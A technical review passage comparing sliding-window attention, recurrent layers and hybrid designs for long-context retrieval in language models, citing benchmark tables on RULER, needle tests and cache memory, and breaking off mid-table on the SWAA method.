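Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so developers often convert an existing one. They can limit its attention to a window plus sinks, which needs no training, or replace its attention with recurrent layers and briefly train the new model to imitate the old one. In August 2026, Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues compared the two approaches on models with 1.3 billion to 72 billion parameters.

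A window of 64 tokens, including 4 sinks, kept 99.0% of the full models' average score on six short benchmarks. QRWKV6 and QRWKV7, conversions to two recurrent RWKV designs, kept 99.1% and 96.1% after training on 350 million to 700 million tokens. The QwQ-32B row looks like an error because its six scores are the same with the window as with full attention. Excluding it lowers the window's average only to 98.9%.

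These benchmarks need very little context, though. *MesaNet* (2025) tested a billion-parameter model with a window of only four tokens. On four of the same six benchmarks, the model averaged 49.0%, or 96% of a full-attention model's score. Guessing would have given 37.5%, or 73% of the full-attention score. Keeping 99% of such an average is therefore weak evidence that a model can use its context.

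The 64-token window failed when the model had to write a longer answer. It cut Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 75.6% to 0.0%. A 512-token window raised the score to 41.7%.

For retrieval, Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues used RULER's tasks except question answering, with texts of up to 16,000 tokens. LoLCATs, the recurrent conversion of Llama in this table, combines linear attention with a small window. Scores are in percent:

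| Original model | Full attention | 64-token window | 128-token window | 512-token window | Recurrent conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.9 | 2.2 | 11.8 | 24.5 | 0.9 (LoLCATs) |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 98.6 | 4.0 | 12.4 | 22.7 | 10.9 (QRWKV7) |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 99.9 | 5.7 | 13.2 | 26.7 | 19.3 (QRWKV6) |

The 512-token window beat every recurrent conversion, but it lost about three quarters of the original score. Part of the remaining quarter came from needles inside the window and the frequent-words task rather than from distant retrieval.

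The ranking also depends on the size of the window. QRWKV7 did better than a 64-token window and slightly worse than a 128-token one. On LongBench, which uses more realistic documents, QRWKV6 scored 27.3 with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, compared with 17.4 for the 512-token window.

### Scores above the window's coverage

On single needles, the windows found more than their coverage predicts. Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues report these scores, in percent, for Llama-3.1-8B on 4,096-token texts:

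| Window | Share of text covered | Repeated filler | Essays | Essays, 32-digit value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 3.1 | 12.6 | 9.2 | 17.2 |
| 256 | 6.3 | 14.6 | 13.8 | 19.6 |
| 512 | 12.5 | 19.0 | 23.0 | 23.0 |

Chance does not explain the difference. With RULER's usual 500 examples, a model that found 3.1% of needles on average would almost never score 9%. Lenient scoring is not enough to explain it either, because a model cannot guess a random seven-digit number.

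One possible explanation is that information passed from layer to layer beyond the window. Llama 3.1 8B relayed codes this way in DeLise and Cromelin's tests, but it only had to choose among four codes. Here it had to write out the value. To score 9–17% by relaying, the model with the 128-token window would have had to retrieve every needle from the last three to five and a half windows.

The scores fit a relay poorly. The surplus over coverage is between 6 and 14 points for all three windows, although a relay should reach further when each hop is longer. The two smaller windows also did better with 32-digit values than with seven-digit numbers, although the longer values contain over five times as much information to pass along.

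Needle placement explains at least some of the surplus. On essays labeled as 512 tokens long, the model with the 128-token window found every needle, though its window should cover only a quarter of the text. Liger-GLA, a recurrent conversion with the same window, also scored 100% there, but only 1.6% at 1,024 tokens. Either the needles in the shortest texts were close to the end, or the texts were much shorter than their label. If the 4,096-token texts had similar irregularities, the real coverage was higher than 3.1%.

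In *MesaNet*, a model trained from scratch with a 1,024-token window scored 51.8% on 2,048-token texts and 24.3% on 4,096-token texts with repeated filler. These scores almost exactly match the window's coverage of 50% and 25%, so relays seem to have added nothing in that model. Needle placement is a more likely explanation than relays for most of the surplus in the Llama results, but only scores broken down by the needle's distance from the question could confirm this.

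For these single-needle tests, Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues ran the sliding-window models themselves but took the scores for the recurrent conversions LoLCATs and Liger-GLA from earlier work. Differences in prompts or needle placement could therefore account for part of the gap. They ran every method themselves for the longer RULER tests in the previous table.

### Windows and states trained from scratch

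The August 2026 results support using a window when there is little money for training, as Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues recommend. They do not show that windows remember better than recurrent states in general, because the recurrent layers had very little training. Even 700 million tokens is only a five-thousandth of what the 8-billion-parameter Mamba-2 received. When the researchers converted Qwen3-8B to Gated DeltaNet with about 100 million tokens, its MMLU score fell from 74.9% to 27.5%, barely above guessing. The conversion failed, so this score is not a fair measure of Gated DeltaNet itself. The researchers also left out models with some full-attention layers.

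*MesaNet* provides a better test of the two kinds of memory because its models differ mainly in the layer that handles earlier tokens. The billion-parameter models all train on the same 50 billion tokens in the same order, in sequences of 2,048 tokens, and each has a separately tuned learning rate.

One of them uses a new recurrent layer, the Mesa layer, which tries to remove the interference between stored associations. Besides the usual state S_t, it keeps a second matrix H_t that records how the keys overlap:

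H_t = γ_t H_(t-1) + β_t k_t k_t^T, read with o_t = S_t (H_t + Λ)^(-1) q_t

Here γ_t controls decay, β_t controls how strongly the layer writes, and Λ keeps the calculation stable. In the earlier example of two keys with a dot product of 0.6, the Mesa layer with a very small Λ returns v_1 for k_1 and v_2 for k_2, whereas the delta rule returns only the newer value exactly. But the Mesa layer has to store a second matrix and solve a system of equations at every token.

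The table below gives average perplexity on six datasets, average accuracy at extracting information from documents or answering questions about them, and accuracy on single-needle retrieval. Accuracies are in percent.

| Model | Perplexity | Document recall | Filler, 2,048 | Filler, 4,096 | Essays, 2,048 | Essays, 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 13.79 | 52.3 | 99.7 | 0.0 | 98.2 | 0.0 |
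| 1,024-token window | 13.97 | 40.8 | 51.8 | 24.3 | 47.5 | 21.6 |
| 64-token window | 15.85 | 26.7 | – | – | – | – |
| Mamba-2 | 14.58 | 37.7 | 79.7 | 0.7 | 51.3 | 0.0 |
| DeltaNet | 14.05 | 40.5 | 99.3 | 96.5 | 68.9 | 27.9 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 13.87 | 39.5 | 98.3 | 96.3 | 52.1 | 11.0 |
| Mesa layer | 13.79 | 41.8 | 99.5 | 95.1 | 66.8 | 17.9 |

The ranking from the conversions no longer holds. In repeated filler, DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet and the Mesa layer found almost every needle, even at twice the training length, while the 1,024-token window found only those it covered. In essays of 2,048 tokens, the recurrent models still scored at least slightly higher than the window. At 4,096 tokens, the window scored higher than all of them except DeltaNet. The essay scores varied widely with the type of key and value (Gated DeltaNet's standard deviation at 2,048 tokens was 34 points), so small differences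 there mean little. Full attention scored zero at 4,096 tokens because the input exceeded its training length.

On document recall, the 1,024-token window and the better recurrent models are almost tied, partly because of where the answers are. In SQuAD, most answers lie in the last 1,000 tokens, and the window beat Gated DeltaNet, 47.7% to 39.8%. In FDA, most answers lie at the very beginning of texts that average 2,000 tokens, and Gated DeltaNet scored 32.1% to the window's 26.7%. Full attention scored 71.0% on FDA. The inputs were at most 2,000 tokens long, so the window covered at least half of each one, but it would cover much less of a longer document.

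The tied models also differ greatly in memory use. All the models use keys of 128 numbers. If the values are equally long, a Gated DeltaNet head needs as much space as 64 cached tokens, a sixteenth of what a 1,024-token window needs. A 64-token window would therefore be a fairer comparison, and it scored 26.7% on document recall, compared with 39.5% for Gated DeltaNet trained from scratch.

Short benchmarks can also favour windows when models are trained on longer texts. In *Short window attention enables long-term memorization*, Cabannes, Beck and colleagues (2025) trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on 16,000-token sequences. A model with only 128-token windows averaged 39.6 on short benchmarks, compared with 38.9 for xLSTM, a recurrent model with a matrix state. But the window-only model had much worse perplexity on code, at 3.04 against 2.60, and did poorly on RULER's needle-retrieval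 tasks. Models that combined sliding-window and xLSTM layers retrieved better than models with either kind alone.

### Newer recurrent designs

More recent designs narrow the gap with full attention but do not close it. *Integral DeltaNet* (2026) compares models with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens. Average document recall was 28.6% for Mamba-2, 32.8% for DeltaNet, 34.7% for Gated DeltaNet and 35.4% for Kimi Delta Attention, compared with 45.6% for a full-attention transformer. The gap depends heavily on the task. Kimi Delta Attention and the transformer both scored about 63% on TriviaQA, but on FDA Kimi Delta Attention scored 30.2% and the transformer 65.7%.

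*Mamba-3* (2026) changes how the recurrent state updates. At each step, the layer writes a weighted mix of the current and previous tokens' associations. It also rotates parts of the state, which lets it track simple patterns such as whether a count is odd or even. Neither change increases how much the state can store. Mamba-3 outperformed Mamba-2 on language-modelling benchmarks at every size tested, but this advantage may not extend to retrieval.

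In *Dual DeltaNet* (2026), a Mamba-3 model retrieved less than the other models tested. The models had 130 million parameters and were trained on about 5 billion tokens. The paper's own design, also called Dual DeltaNet, reorganises how the state stores values. The table shows accuracy in percent as the text grows from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens. The last two rows show a window's coverage for comparison.

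| Model | One needle, filler | One needle, essays | Several keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-3, basic version | 22.2 → 3.4 | 66.2 → 10.0 | 9.0 → 9.2 |
| Gated DeltaNet-2 | 68.8 → 14.2 | 82.8 → 28.4 | 23.8 → 16.8 |
| Kimi Delta Attention | 99.0 → 52.8 | 93.0 → 21.0 | 25.4 → 13.6 |
| Dual DeltaNet | 99.2 → 82.8 | 84.6 → 17.2 | 22.6 → 18.0 |
| Coverage of a 64-token window | 6.3 → 1.6 | 6.3 → 1.6 | 6.3 → 1.6 |
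| Coverage of a 1,024-token window | 100 → 25 | 100 → 25 | 100 → 25 |

All four models scored above the coverage of a 64-token window on these tasks. When the needle was in filler text at 4,096 tokens, Kimi Delta Attention and Dual DeltaNet also scored well above the coverage of a 1,024-token window. With several keys, none of the four models reached the 1,024-token window's coverage. When the needle's value was a 32-digit identifier, none scored above 5.4% at 1,024 tokens or 0.2% at 4,096, so a model with a 64-token window could score higher if it could copy the digits. Models this small may fail for reasons other than memory, and larger ones could rank differently.

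The evidence on RWKV-7 is weaker because it comes from QRWKV7, a model made by briefly converting a transformer. QRWKV7's RULER score of 10.9% is a poor guide to what RWKV-7 could retrieve after full training, since Gated DeltaNet performed very differently when converted than when trained from scratch.

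## Choosing the window size and the share of full attention

Many of the open models released in 2026 keep a few full-attention layers and use windows or recurrent states in the rest. Their developers must choose how many full-attention layers to keep, what kind of layer to put between them and, if they use windows, how long the windows should be. Experiments that restrict one part of such a hybrid at a time show that the full-attention layers do nearly all the long-range retrieval. The other layers influence retrieval mainly by affecting how quickly the full-attention layers learn to do it.

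### Which layers carry distant information

In June 2026, Qiao and colleagues compared seven architectures, training each from scratch on 16K-token sequences from an equal mix of long and short documents. One used full attention in every layer. The other six alternated full-attention layers one for one with layers that need less compute: sliding-window attention with a window of 128, 512 or 2,048 tokens, Mamba-2, Gated DeltaNet, or Lightning Attention (linear attention with a fixed decay rate).

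The researchers trained each architecture at four sizes, from 71 million to 217 million parameters, and on six amounts of text. They then fitted curves of the form

L(N, D) = aN^(−α) + bD^(−β)

where N is the number of parameters without embeddings, D is the number of training tokens, and L is either the validation loss or the logarithm of LongPPL, the perplexity on tokens that depend on distant text. The loss curves of all seven architectures nearly coincided. The LongPPL curves were far apart early in training, with the 2,048-token windows clearly worst, but came together as training continued.

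To see which layers supplied the distant information, Qiao and colleagues took the fully trained 217-million-parameter hybrids and limited one kind of layer at a time to about 2,048 tokens. They limited the recurrent layers by restarting the state from zero, so it covered only the last 2,049 to 3,072 tokens. In every hybrid, LongPPL rose sharply when they limited full attention and barely changed when they limited the sliding-window or recurrent layers. The small change was inevitable for the sliding-window layers, since none of their windows exceeds 2,048 tokens, but it is more informative for the recurrent layers, whose states could have held information from the whole text.

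Classifiers gave the same picture layer by layer. The researchers hid one of eight possible numbers in a 16K-token text, asked for it at the end, and trained a classifier on the last token's vector after each of the 18 layers. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The table shows the largest jump in each hybrid, in percent:

| Cheaper layers | Before a full-attention layer | After it | After the next cheaper layer |
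|---|---|---|---|
| 128-token windows | 33.1 | 76.6 | 61.5 |
| 512-token windows | 28.3 | 86.2 | 78.6 |
| 2,048-token windows | 32.6 | 69.0 | 66.2 |
| Lightning Attention | 23.0 | 67.0 | 64.5 |
| Mamba-2 | 15.1 | 61.7 | 53.6 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 27.1 | 74.4 | 63.8 |

In every hybrid, the number became much easier to read after a full-attention layer and slightly harder after the next layer.

The recurrent layers had two handicaps, but neither seems to explain the result. To keep the models equal in size, Qiao and colleagues gave Gated DeltaNet keys and values of only 46 numbers, so each head's state held 2,116 numbers instead of the 16,384 in the earlier examples. Identifying one of eight numbers takes only three bits, so the smaller state should still have had enough room. The team also left out the short convolution, which is very important for recall in purely recurrent models. But in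 a check on the smallest Gated DeltaNet hybrid, LongPPL after the longest training was lower without the convolution (11.01) than with it (11.36).

Hybrid models also depend on their windowed and recurrent heads. In *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1*, Liu, He and Qiu (2026) built hybrids that mix different kinds of heads within each layer, then added random noise to one kind at a time. On 4K-token texts, noise in the windowed or recurrent heads lowered RULER scores more than the same noise in the full-attention heads. A 128-token window covers only a small part of a 4K-token text, so the windowed heads presumably help process what the full-attention heads retrieve.

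### Keeping only the cache or only the state

The Tsinghua researchers built small models for their experiment. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues tested nine released hybrids, with 3 billion to 48 billion parameters, in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (September 2026). They let a model read a short context, erased either the KV cache or the recurrent state, then asked it a question.

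In one task, the context was a dictionary of 15 to 30 entries and the question asked for one value. In another, the context told the model to answer only in a certain language, and an ordinary question followed in a different one. These are the scores, in percent, for six of the nine models:

| Model | Lookup: both kept | Cache only | State only | Language: both kept | Cache only | State only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
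| Qwen3.5-4B | 100 | 89 | 0 | 97 | 1 | 70 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100 | 99 | 0 | 99 | 8 | 83 |
| Falcon-H1-3B | 100 | 64 | 0 | 94 | 1 | 79 |
| Falcon-H1-34B | 100 | 85 | 0 | 96 | 25 | 41 |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 99 | 94 | 0 | 94 | 0 | 77 |
| Olmo Hybrid 7B | 99 | 99 | 0 | 97 | 1 | 72 |

No model retrieved a single value with only the recurrent state. Most models kept most of their lookup accuracy with only the cache, but they did not follow the language instruction. All but the two larger Falcon models, seven of the nine tested, also did better with the state alone than with the cache alone when the context described a character to imitate, such as a pirate.

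Erasing half of a model's memory puts it in a condition that never occurred in training, which could itself cause failures. Afendulev and colleagues therefore ran a second test without erasing anything. They had each model read two contexts with different dictionary values and different language instructions, then combined the cache from one context with the state from the other. Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B always used the value from the cache's context and the language from the state's context. Falcon-H1-34B also always used the value from the cache's context, but it used the language from the state's context in only 71–72% of cases.

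The cache did contain the language instruction. With only the cache, Qwen3.5-9B could name the requested language 90% of the time when asked, though it almost never answered in that language. With only the state, models retained something closer to the gist of a text. After reading a list of words such as "bed", "pillow" and "dream", Qwen3.5-4B wrongly reported that related words such as "sleep" were on the list 87% of the time, compared with 10% for unrelated words. Qwen3.5-27B showed no such difference between cache and state, accepting 29% of the related words with either one alone.

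Thirty dictionary entries are far too few to fill these states, and purely recurrent models can retrieve from lists that short. The most likely explanation is that recurrent layers trained beside full attention never learn exact lookup because the attention layers already provide it. The recurrent layers can still contribute to retrieval by helping to write the cache, even if their states are useless for reading it, because the cached keys and values are computed from vectors that earlier recurrent layers have processed. Because the contexts were short, the results also don't show whether a language instruction would survive in the state through 100,000 tokens of other text.

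### How a large window slows the learning of retrieval

LongPPL was worst in the hybrid with the longest windows, which seems odd if the full-attention layers retrieve the distant facts. Qiao and colleagues call this effect "large-window laziness" and attribute it to what the model can learn from ordinary text.

Suppose 100 tokens in a training text repeat a name or number from earlier in the text. The previous mention is within 128 tokens for 60 of them, between 128 and 2,048 tokens back for 30, and further back for 10. With 128-token windows, only the full-attention layers can directly look up the 40 mentions outside the window, so all 40 tokens help train those layers to retrieve. With 2,048-token windows, the windowed layers can handle 90 of the 100 tokens, which leaves only 10 to train long-range retrieval.

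To estimate how much real text teaches at each distance, the researchers measured the gradient influence

G(d) = average of ‖∂s / ∂e_(T−d)‖

where e_(T−d) is the input vector of the token d places before the end of the text, and s is the sum of the model's scores for all possible next tokens, averaged over the last 20 positions. G(d) describes how much a small change to that token would change the predictions. They used Llama-3.1-8B, on the assumption that the result reflects the text more than the model. The influence was still substantial between 512 and 2,048 tokens, then fell to a flat baseline. A 2,048-token window therefore covers nearly all the distances that teach the model much, while a 512-token window leaves out a good part of them. The measurements by Scheibner and colleagues on web text point to the same limit. Both results are averages, so they can hide a few tokens that depend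 heavily on something further back.

More direct evidence comes from retrieval heads, the attention heads that find relevant tokens far back in a text and copy them. Earlier work by Wu and colleagues had identified such heads in transformers. Qiao and colleagues picked the two full-attention heads in each trained hybrid that gave the most attention to a hidden needle, then examined the same heads at earlier points in training. They measured how widely each head spread its attention with

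H = −(1 / ln n) Σ_j a_j ln a_j

where n is the number of tokens the head can see and a_j is the weight on token j. H is 1 if the weight is spread evenly and 0 if it is all on one token. A head that divides its attention equally between two tokens out of 16,000 has an H of 0.07.

In the hybrid with 2,048-token windows, H stayed high for much longer than in the others, and the heads' query and key matrices approached their final values more slowly. In a separate run of 4,000 training steps with this hybrid, the head that later became the retrieval head received almost no useful gradient until about step 1,500. Other heads in the same model had no such delay, so a general training problem is unlikely.

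### SWAX and random window sizes

The same thing happens when the long-range layers are recurrent. Cabannes and colleagues built SWAX, which alternates sliding-window attention layers one for one with xLSTM layers. It has no full attention, so its memory is bounded. They trained 1.4-billion-parameter versions with windows of 128, 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens.

The 2,048-token version had the best perplexity of the five on code, 2.523 compared with 2.551 for the 128-token version. But the 128-token version did best on RULER's needle tasks, averaging roughly 34% compared with 18% for the 2,048-token version. On single needles in texts of 131K tokens, the versions with short windows found about 30% and the 2,048-token version found almost none. That version scored about the same as a model with 2,048-token windows and no xLSTM layers, so its recurrent layers seem to have added nothing to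 retrieval.

Short windows have a cost on short tasks, because many prompts don't fit into 128 tokens. Cabannes and colleagues therefore changed the window at random during training. For each batch, they set it to 128 tokens with a certain probability and otherwise to 2,048. In the last 10% of training they used only the long window, which was also the one they used for testing. These are the results at 7 billion parameters, with accuracies in percent:

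| Model | Perplexity on code | Short benchmarks | All needle tasks | Needles with several keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xLSTM only | – | 48.2 | 37.2 | 10.1 |
| SWAX, 128-token window | 2.291 | 48.8 | 34.8 | 10.0 |
| SWAX, 2,048-token window | 2.283 | 49.3 | 29.5 | 12.3 |
| SWAX, random window | 2.272 | 49.5 | 37.9 | 17.9 |

The random window did best on every measure. The probability of using the short window took some tuning. A value of 0.5 worked at 1.4 billion parameters but gave only 30.8% on the needle tasks at 7 billion, where the researchers used 0.75. With fixed windows, the short one led the long one by 5 points instead of 16, and it lost when there were several keys. The larger xLSTM retrieved more without any windows than with fixed windows of either length.

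The case for short windows is weaker on more realistic tasks. The 1.4-billion-parameter SWAX scored 11.1 on LongBench and 7.3 on BABILong with the fixed 2,048-token window, compared with 10.7 and 4.7 with the 128-token one. The random window beat both fixed windows. But when Cabannes and colleagues replaced xLSTM with Gated DeltaNet, the fixed long window did best on both benchmarks, although it scored 12 points below the random window on needle tests with several queries. All these LongBench and BABILong scores are low, so the differences may mean little.

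### When a longer window helps

Xiaomi has tested window sizes in much larger hybrids that keep some full attention. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) compares models with 32 billion parameters, trained on 250 billion tokens in 8K-token sequences and then on 40 billion in 32K-token sequences. Its long-context scores are:

| Model | RULER at 32K | NoLiMa | MRCR | GSM-Infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
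| Full attention only | 89.4 | 49.7 | 32.5 | 12.3 |
| Hybrid, 128-token windows | 89.4 | 51.2 | 34.4 | 17.3 |
| Hybrid, 512-token windows | 84.7 | 38.5 | 19.6 | 17.2 |

The hybrids each scored 58.3% on MMLU, so a test of general knowledge would not have revealed the difference. Xiaomi's explanation, similar to that of Qiao and colleagues, is that with a short window the windowed layers process nearby text and full attention processes everything else, while a longer window makes this division less clear. The short window also depends on learned attention sinks like those in gpt-oss. Without them, the hybrid with 128-token windows scored 54.9% on MMLU.

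Liu and colleagues found the opposite for models that continue training on longer texts. They trained hybrids with 376 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens in 4K-token sequences, then on another 5 billion in 32K-token sequences. After the first stage, the hybrids with 128-token windows performed better on texts longer than the training sequences than those with recurrent layers did. After the second stage, the recurrent hybrids performed better.

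In the windowed hybrids, the extra training lowered the loss a lot on tokens near the start of a text and very little on tokens far into it. The query and key matrices changed much more in the windowed layers than in the full-attention layers, even though the windowed layers still could not attend beyond 128 tokens. When Liu and colleagues lengthened the windows at the start of the second stage, long-text performance improved, and 2,048 tokens worked best of the six sizes they tried. Adding the training method of Fang and colleagues, which gives more weight to tokens whose prediction benefits from distant text, made the windowed hybrids competitive with Gated DeltaNet hybrids.

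These results are compatible if the best window size depends on the stage of training. Short windows early on force the long-range layers to learn retrieval, and once they have learned it, longer windows do less harm. SWAX training follows this order, with window sizes chosen at random until the short ones are dropped for the last tenth. Xiaomi compared only fixed windows, and it remains unknown whether changing the window during training would help a 32-billion-parameter model.

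### Layer ratios in released models

Developers have settled on a fairly narrow range of ratios of windowed to full-attention layers, but their window sizes vary widely. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI that use 4,096-token windows in three of every four layers and always use full attention in the last layer. Google's Gemma 2 has one windowed layer for each full-attention layer, with windows of about 4,000 tokens. Gemma 3 has five windowed layers for each full-attention layer and shortens the windows to 1,024 tokens. According to Raschka, Google's tests showed that this change had little effect on perplexity, but that is weak evidence about retrieval. Xiaomi uses 128-token windows and kept them in its October 2026 models, described in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026).

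*The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026), an inventory of 59 releases, gives the ratios below for Gemma 4, Qwen and Step-3.7-Flash. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports those for Kimi K3 from the model's published configuration.

| Model | Cheaper layers | Cheaper layers to full-attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1,024-token windows | 5:1 |
| Gemma 4 | Windows | 4:1 or 5:1 |
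| Olmo 3 | 4,096-token windows | 3:1 |
| Step-3.7-Flash | Windows | 3:1 |
| MiMo-V2-Flash, MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 128-token windows | 39:9 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 128-token windows | 60:10 |
| Qwen3.5, Qwen3.8-2.4T | Gated DeltaNet | 3:1 |
| Kimi K3 | Kimi Delta Attention | 69:24 |

Some developers still use full attention in every layer, as in MiniMax-M2 and the small MiniCPM5-2B (September 2026). Others now make the long-range layers more efficient too. According to Raschka (2026), in *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week*, Kimi K3.1 Pro keeps the 69 recurrent layers of K3 but replaces the other 24 with sparse-attention layers.

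The share of full-attention layers affects memory much more than the window size does. MiMo-V2-Flash has keys of 192 numbers and values of 128. Each full-attention layer has 4 key-value heads, so with 2-byte numbers it stores 4 × (192 + 128) × 2 = 2,560 bytes per token. The nine full-attention layers together store 22.5 KiB per token, or 2,880 MiB for a text of 131,072 tokens. The windowed layers have 8 key-value heads and store 5,120 bytes per token, but they keep only 128 tokens, so all 39 take 24 MiB. If all 48 layers used full attention with 4 key-value heads, the cache would be 15 GiB, about 5.3 times as large.

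The 39 layers would take 195 MiB with 1,024-token windows and 780 MiB with 4,096-token windows. Shortening the windows from 1,024 tokens to 128 saves 171 MiB, about half of what a single full-attention layer takes at this length. For long texts, a very short window is preferable more for its effect on training than for the memory it saves.

Compressing the cache of the full-attention layers also saves memory. Kimi K3 stores one vector of 512 numbers per token in each of these layers instead of separate keys and values for every head. With 24 such layers and 2 bytes per number, that comes to 24 KiB per token. Kimi K3 therefore needs about as much cache per token as MiMo-V2-Flash, although it has 2.8 trillion parameters and MiMo-V2-Flash has 309 billion.

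There is less evidence on how many full-attention layers a model needs. Qiao and colleagues compared hybrids with 128-token windows that had either one or three windowed layers per full-attention layer. The loss was almost the same, but in the smallest models LongPPL was worse with fewer full-attention layers. This gap closed as the models grew. They suggest that the smallest models had too few full-attention layers, in which case the number matters more than the ratio. Waleffe and colleagues' hybrid retrieved well with only four full-attention layers, which is consistent with this explanation.

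### Whether the kind of cheaper layer matters

Qiao and colleagues conclude that the choice of efficient layer makes little difference after enough training, and that developers should improve the full-attention layers instead. Removing the position encoding from those layers raised the average needle score of a 0.66-billion-parameter hybrid from 65.9% to 82.3% on 16K-token texts. But it lowered the score for finding frequent words from 35.0% to 0.5%.

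Other researchers keep improving recurrent layers. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) explains, for example, that the separate decay rates in Kimi Delta Attention let a layer clear some parts of its state while preserving others. But newer designs don't always retrieve better. *Gated Slot Attention-2* reports that Gated DeltaNet-2 averaged 26.0% over 28 combinations of RULER task and text length, while the original Gated DeltaNet averaged 27.8%. Combined with sliding windows, they scored 28.5% and 29.9%, respectively.

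The strongest evidence that the cheaper layer does matter comes from Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*. They replaced the windowed layers of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 with Gated DeltaNet, kept the 3:1 ratio and trained the model on 6 trillion tokens. It reached the same loss on web text as Olmo 3 with 35% fewer tokens, whereas the loss curves of Qiao and colleagues' architectures had nearly coincided. Its RULER scores were also higher on long texts:

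| Model | Adaptation to long texts | 4K | 16K | 32K | 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | Rescaled positions | 95.8 | 83.2 | 78.9 | 70.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid | Rescaled positions | 92.8 | 90.0 | 84.7 | 76.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid | No position encoding | 92.2 | 88.4 | 86.2 | 85.0 |

Of the 14.1-point gain at 64K, 8.1 points come from removing the position encoding from the full-attention layers. The other 6 points come with the switch to Gated DeltaNet, but Olmo 3 is a weak baseline for judging that switch because its windows are 4,096 tokens long, twice the length that slowed the retrieval heads in the Tsinghua experiments. Those 6 points could reflect a benefit from Gated DeltaNet or harm from the long windows. The later stages of training also differed slightly.

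Better recurrence may help with tasks other than retrieval. Merrill and colleagues prove that hybrids of attention and Gated DeltaNet can solve some problems related to running code that neither kind of layer can solve alone. Neither LongPPL nor a needle test would detect that advantage.

The experiments also differ greatly in how long they trained each model for its size:

| Study | Model size | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
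|---|---|---|---|
| Qiao and colleagues, all seven architectures | 0.2 billion | 104 billion | 480 |
| Liu and colleagues | 1 billion | 55 billion | 55 |
| Cabannes and colleagues | 1.4 billion | 150 billion | 107 |
| Cabannes and colleagues | 7 billion | 150 billion | 21 |
| Xiaomi, comparison of windows | 32 billion | 290 billion | 9 |
| Merrill and colleagues | 7 billion | 6 trillion | 860 |

Qiao and colleagues predict large differences early in training and small ones later. The experiments by Liu, Cabannes and Xiaomi all stopped early by this measure, so their large effects don't contradict the prediction. But the prediction is based on very small models. At 0.66 billion parameters, Qiao and colleagues checked only the full-attention model and the hybrid with 128-token windows.

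Of the larger models, only Olmo Hybrid was trained for a comparably long time, and the difference had not disappeared in that model. Training the same 7-billion-parameter model on the same data with 128-token windows would show how much of the difference is due to recurrence.

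## Other ways to recover distant information

Two alternatives to adding full-attention layers can recover distant facts while keeping memory bounded: repeating the input, and combining windows with recurrent states in a few layers. Generating with full attention, saving old recurrent states and selecting old blocks of text all need storage that grows with context length, and only some of them need less than a full KV cache.

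### Repeating the input

*Just read twice* (Arora, Timalsina et al., 2024) repeats the whole prompt, so a recurrent model reads the document, the question, and then both again. When the model reaches the second copy of the document, its state already holds the question, so it can store the relevant facts more strongly than the rest.

The researchers explain the benefit of repeating the input with a problem in which a model reads a set A, then a set B, and must find the elements they share. In a single pass, the state has to hold all of A, because any of its elements could appear in B. If A has 1,000 elements and B has 10, the model must hold 1,000, although 10 would be enough if B came first. Repeating the input gives the order A, B, A, B, so B comes before the second copy of A. The researchers prove that a recurrent model can then solve the problem with only enough memory for the smaller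 set, and that gated convolutions don't get this saving.

They tested the method on 16 existing models without retraining them, using six tasks about documents. The prompts had up to about 1,000 tokens, or 2,000 with the repetition. Accuracy rose by 11.0 points on average. The paper describes all 16 models as recurrent, but two of them are full-attention transformers, and these gained almost as much as the others. Three of the models have 1.3 billion parameters and trained on the same 50 billion tokens (Based is a form of linear attention with a large state). Their average accuracies, in percent, were:

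| Model | One copy | Two copies | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 47.8 | 57.8 | 10.0 |
| Based | 40.3 | 51.8 | 11.5 |
| Mamba | 34.7 | 46.5 | 11.8 |

Reading twice narrowed Mamba's gap to the transformer only from 13.1 points to 11.3, so most of the gain has little to do with bounded memory. When the question follows the document, the document's tokens can attend to it only in the second copy, which is probably why full attention also benefits.

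Reading the text twice takes longer but doesn't enlarge the state. In a speed test with texts of 32,768 tokens, Based took 4.5 milliseconds to process one copy and 9.0 to process two, while full attention took 107.8 for one. Both copies have to fit within the length the model can handle, so a model that breaks down after 2,048 tokens could read a text of only about 1,000 tokens twice. Putting the question before a single copy of the text adds almost no reading time, so it is worth trying first.

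Arora and colleagues also trained JRT-RNN, a recurrent model that processes the first 1,024 tokens in both directions, so what it stores about a fact can depend on a question that comes later. With 1.3 billion parameters, it averaged 49.5%, compared with 51.4% for a transformer and 42.6% for Based. However, it read two copies of the shortest documents, while the other models read one. On FDA documents cut to 2,000 tokens, which are longer than the part JRT-RNN reads in both directions, it scored 55.2%, compared with 36.1% for Based and 79.7% for the transformer.

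### Reading with windows and generating with full attention

*SWAA* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) restricts a full-attention model to sliding windows only while it reads the prompt. Each token it then generates can attend to the whole text. The keys and values of an old fact are still in the cache, so the model can retrieve the fact directly, without relying on information passed from window to window.

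They tested this on two versions of Qwen3-4B, one that usually answers briefly and one that reasons step by step first. The windows were 2,000 tokens long. One test asked questions about chat histories averaging 24,000 tokens, and another was RULER's task with several queries, at 128,000 tokens. These are some of the accuracies, in percent:

| Setup | Chats, brief answers | Chats, reasoning | RULER, reasoning |
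|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 62.0 | 73.0 | 85.6 |
| Windows throughout | 11.0 | 3.2 | 0.0 |
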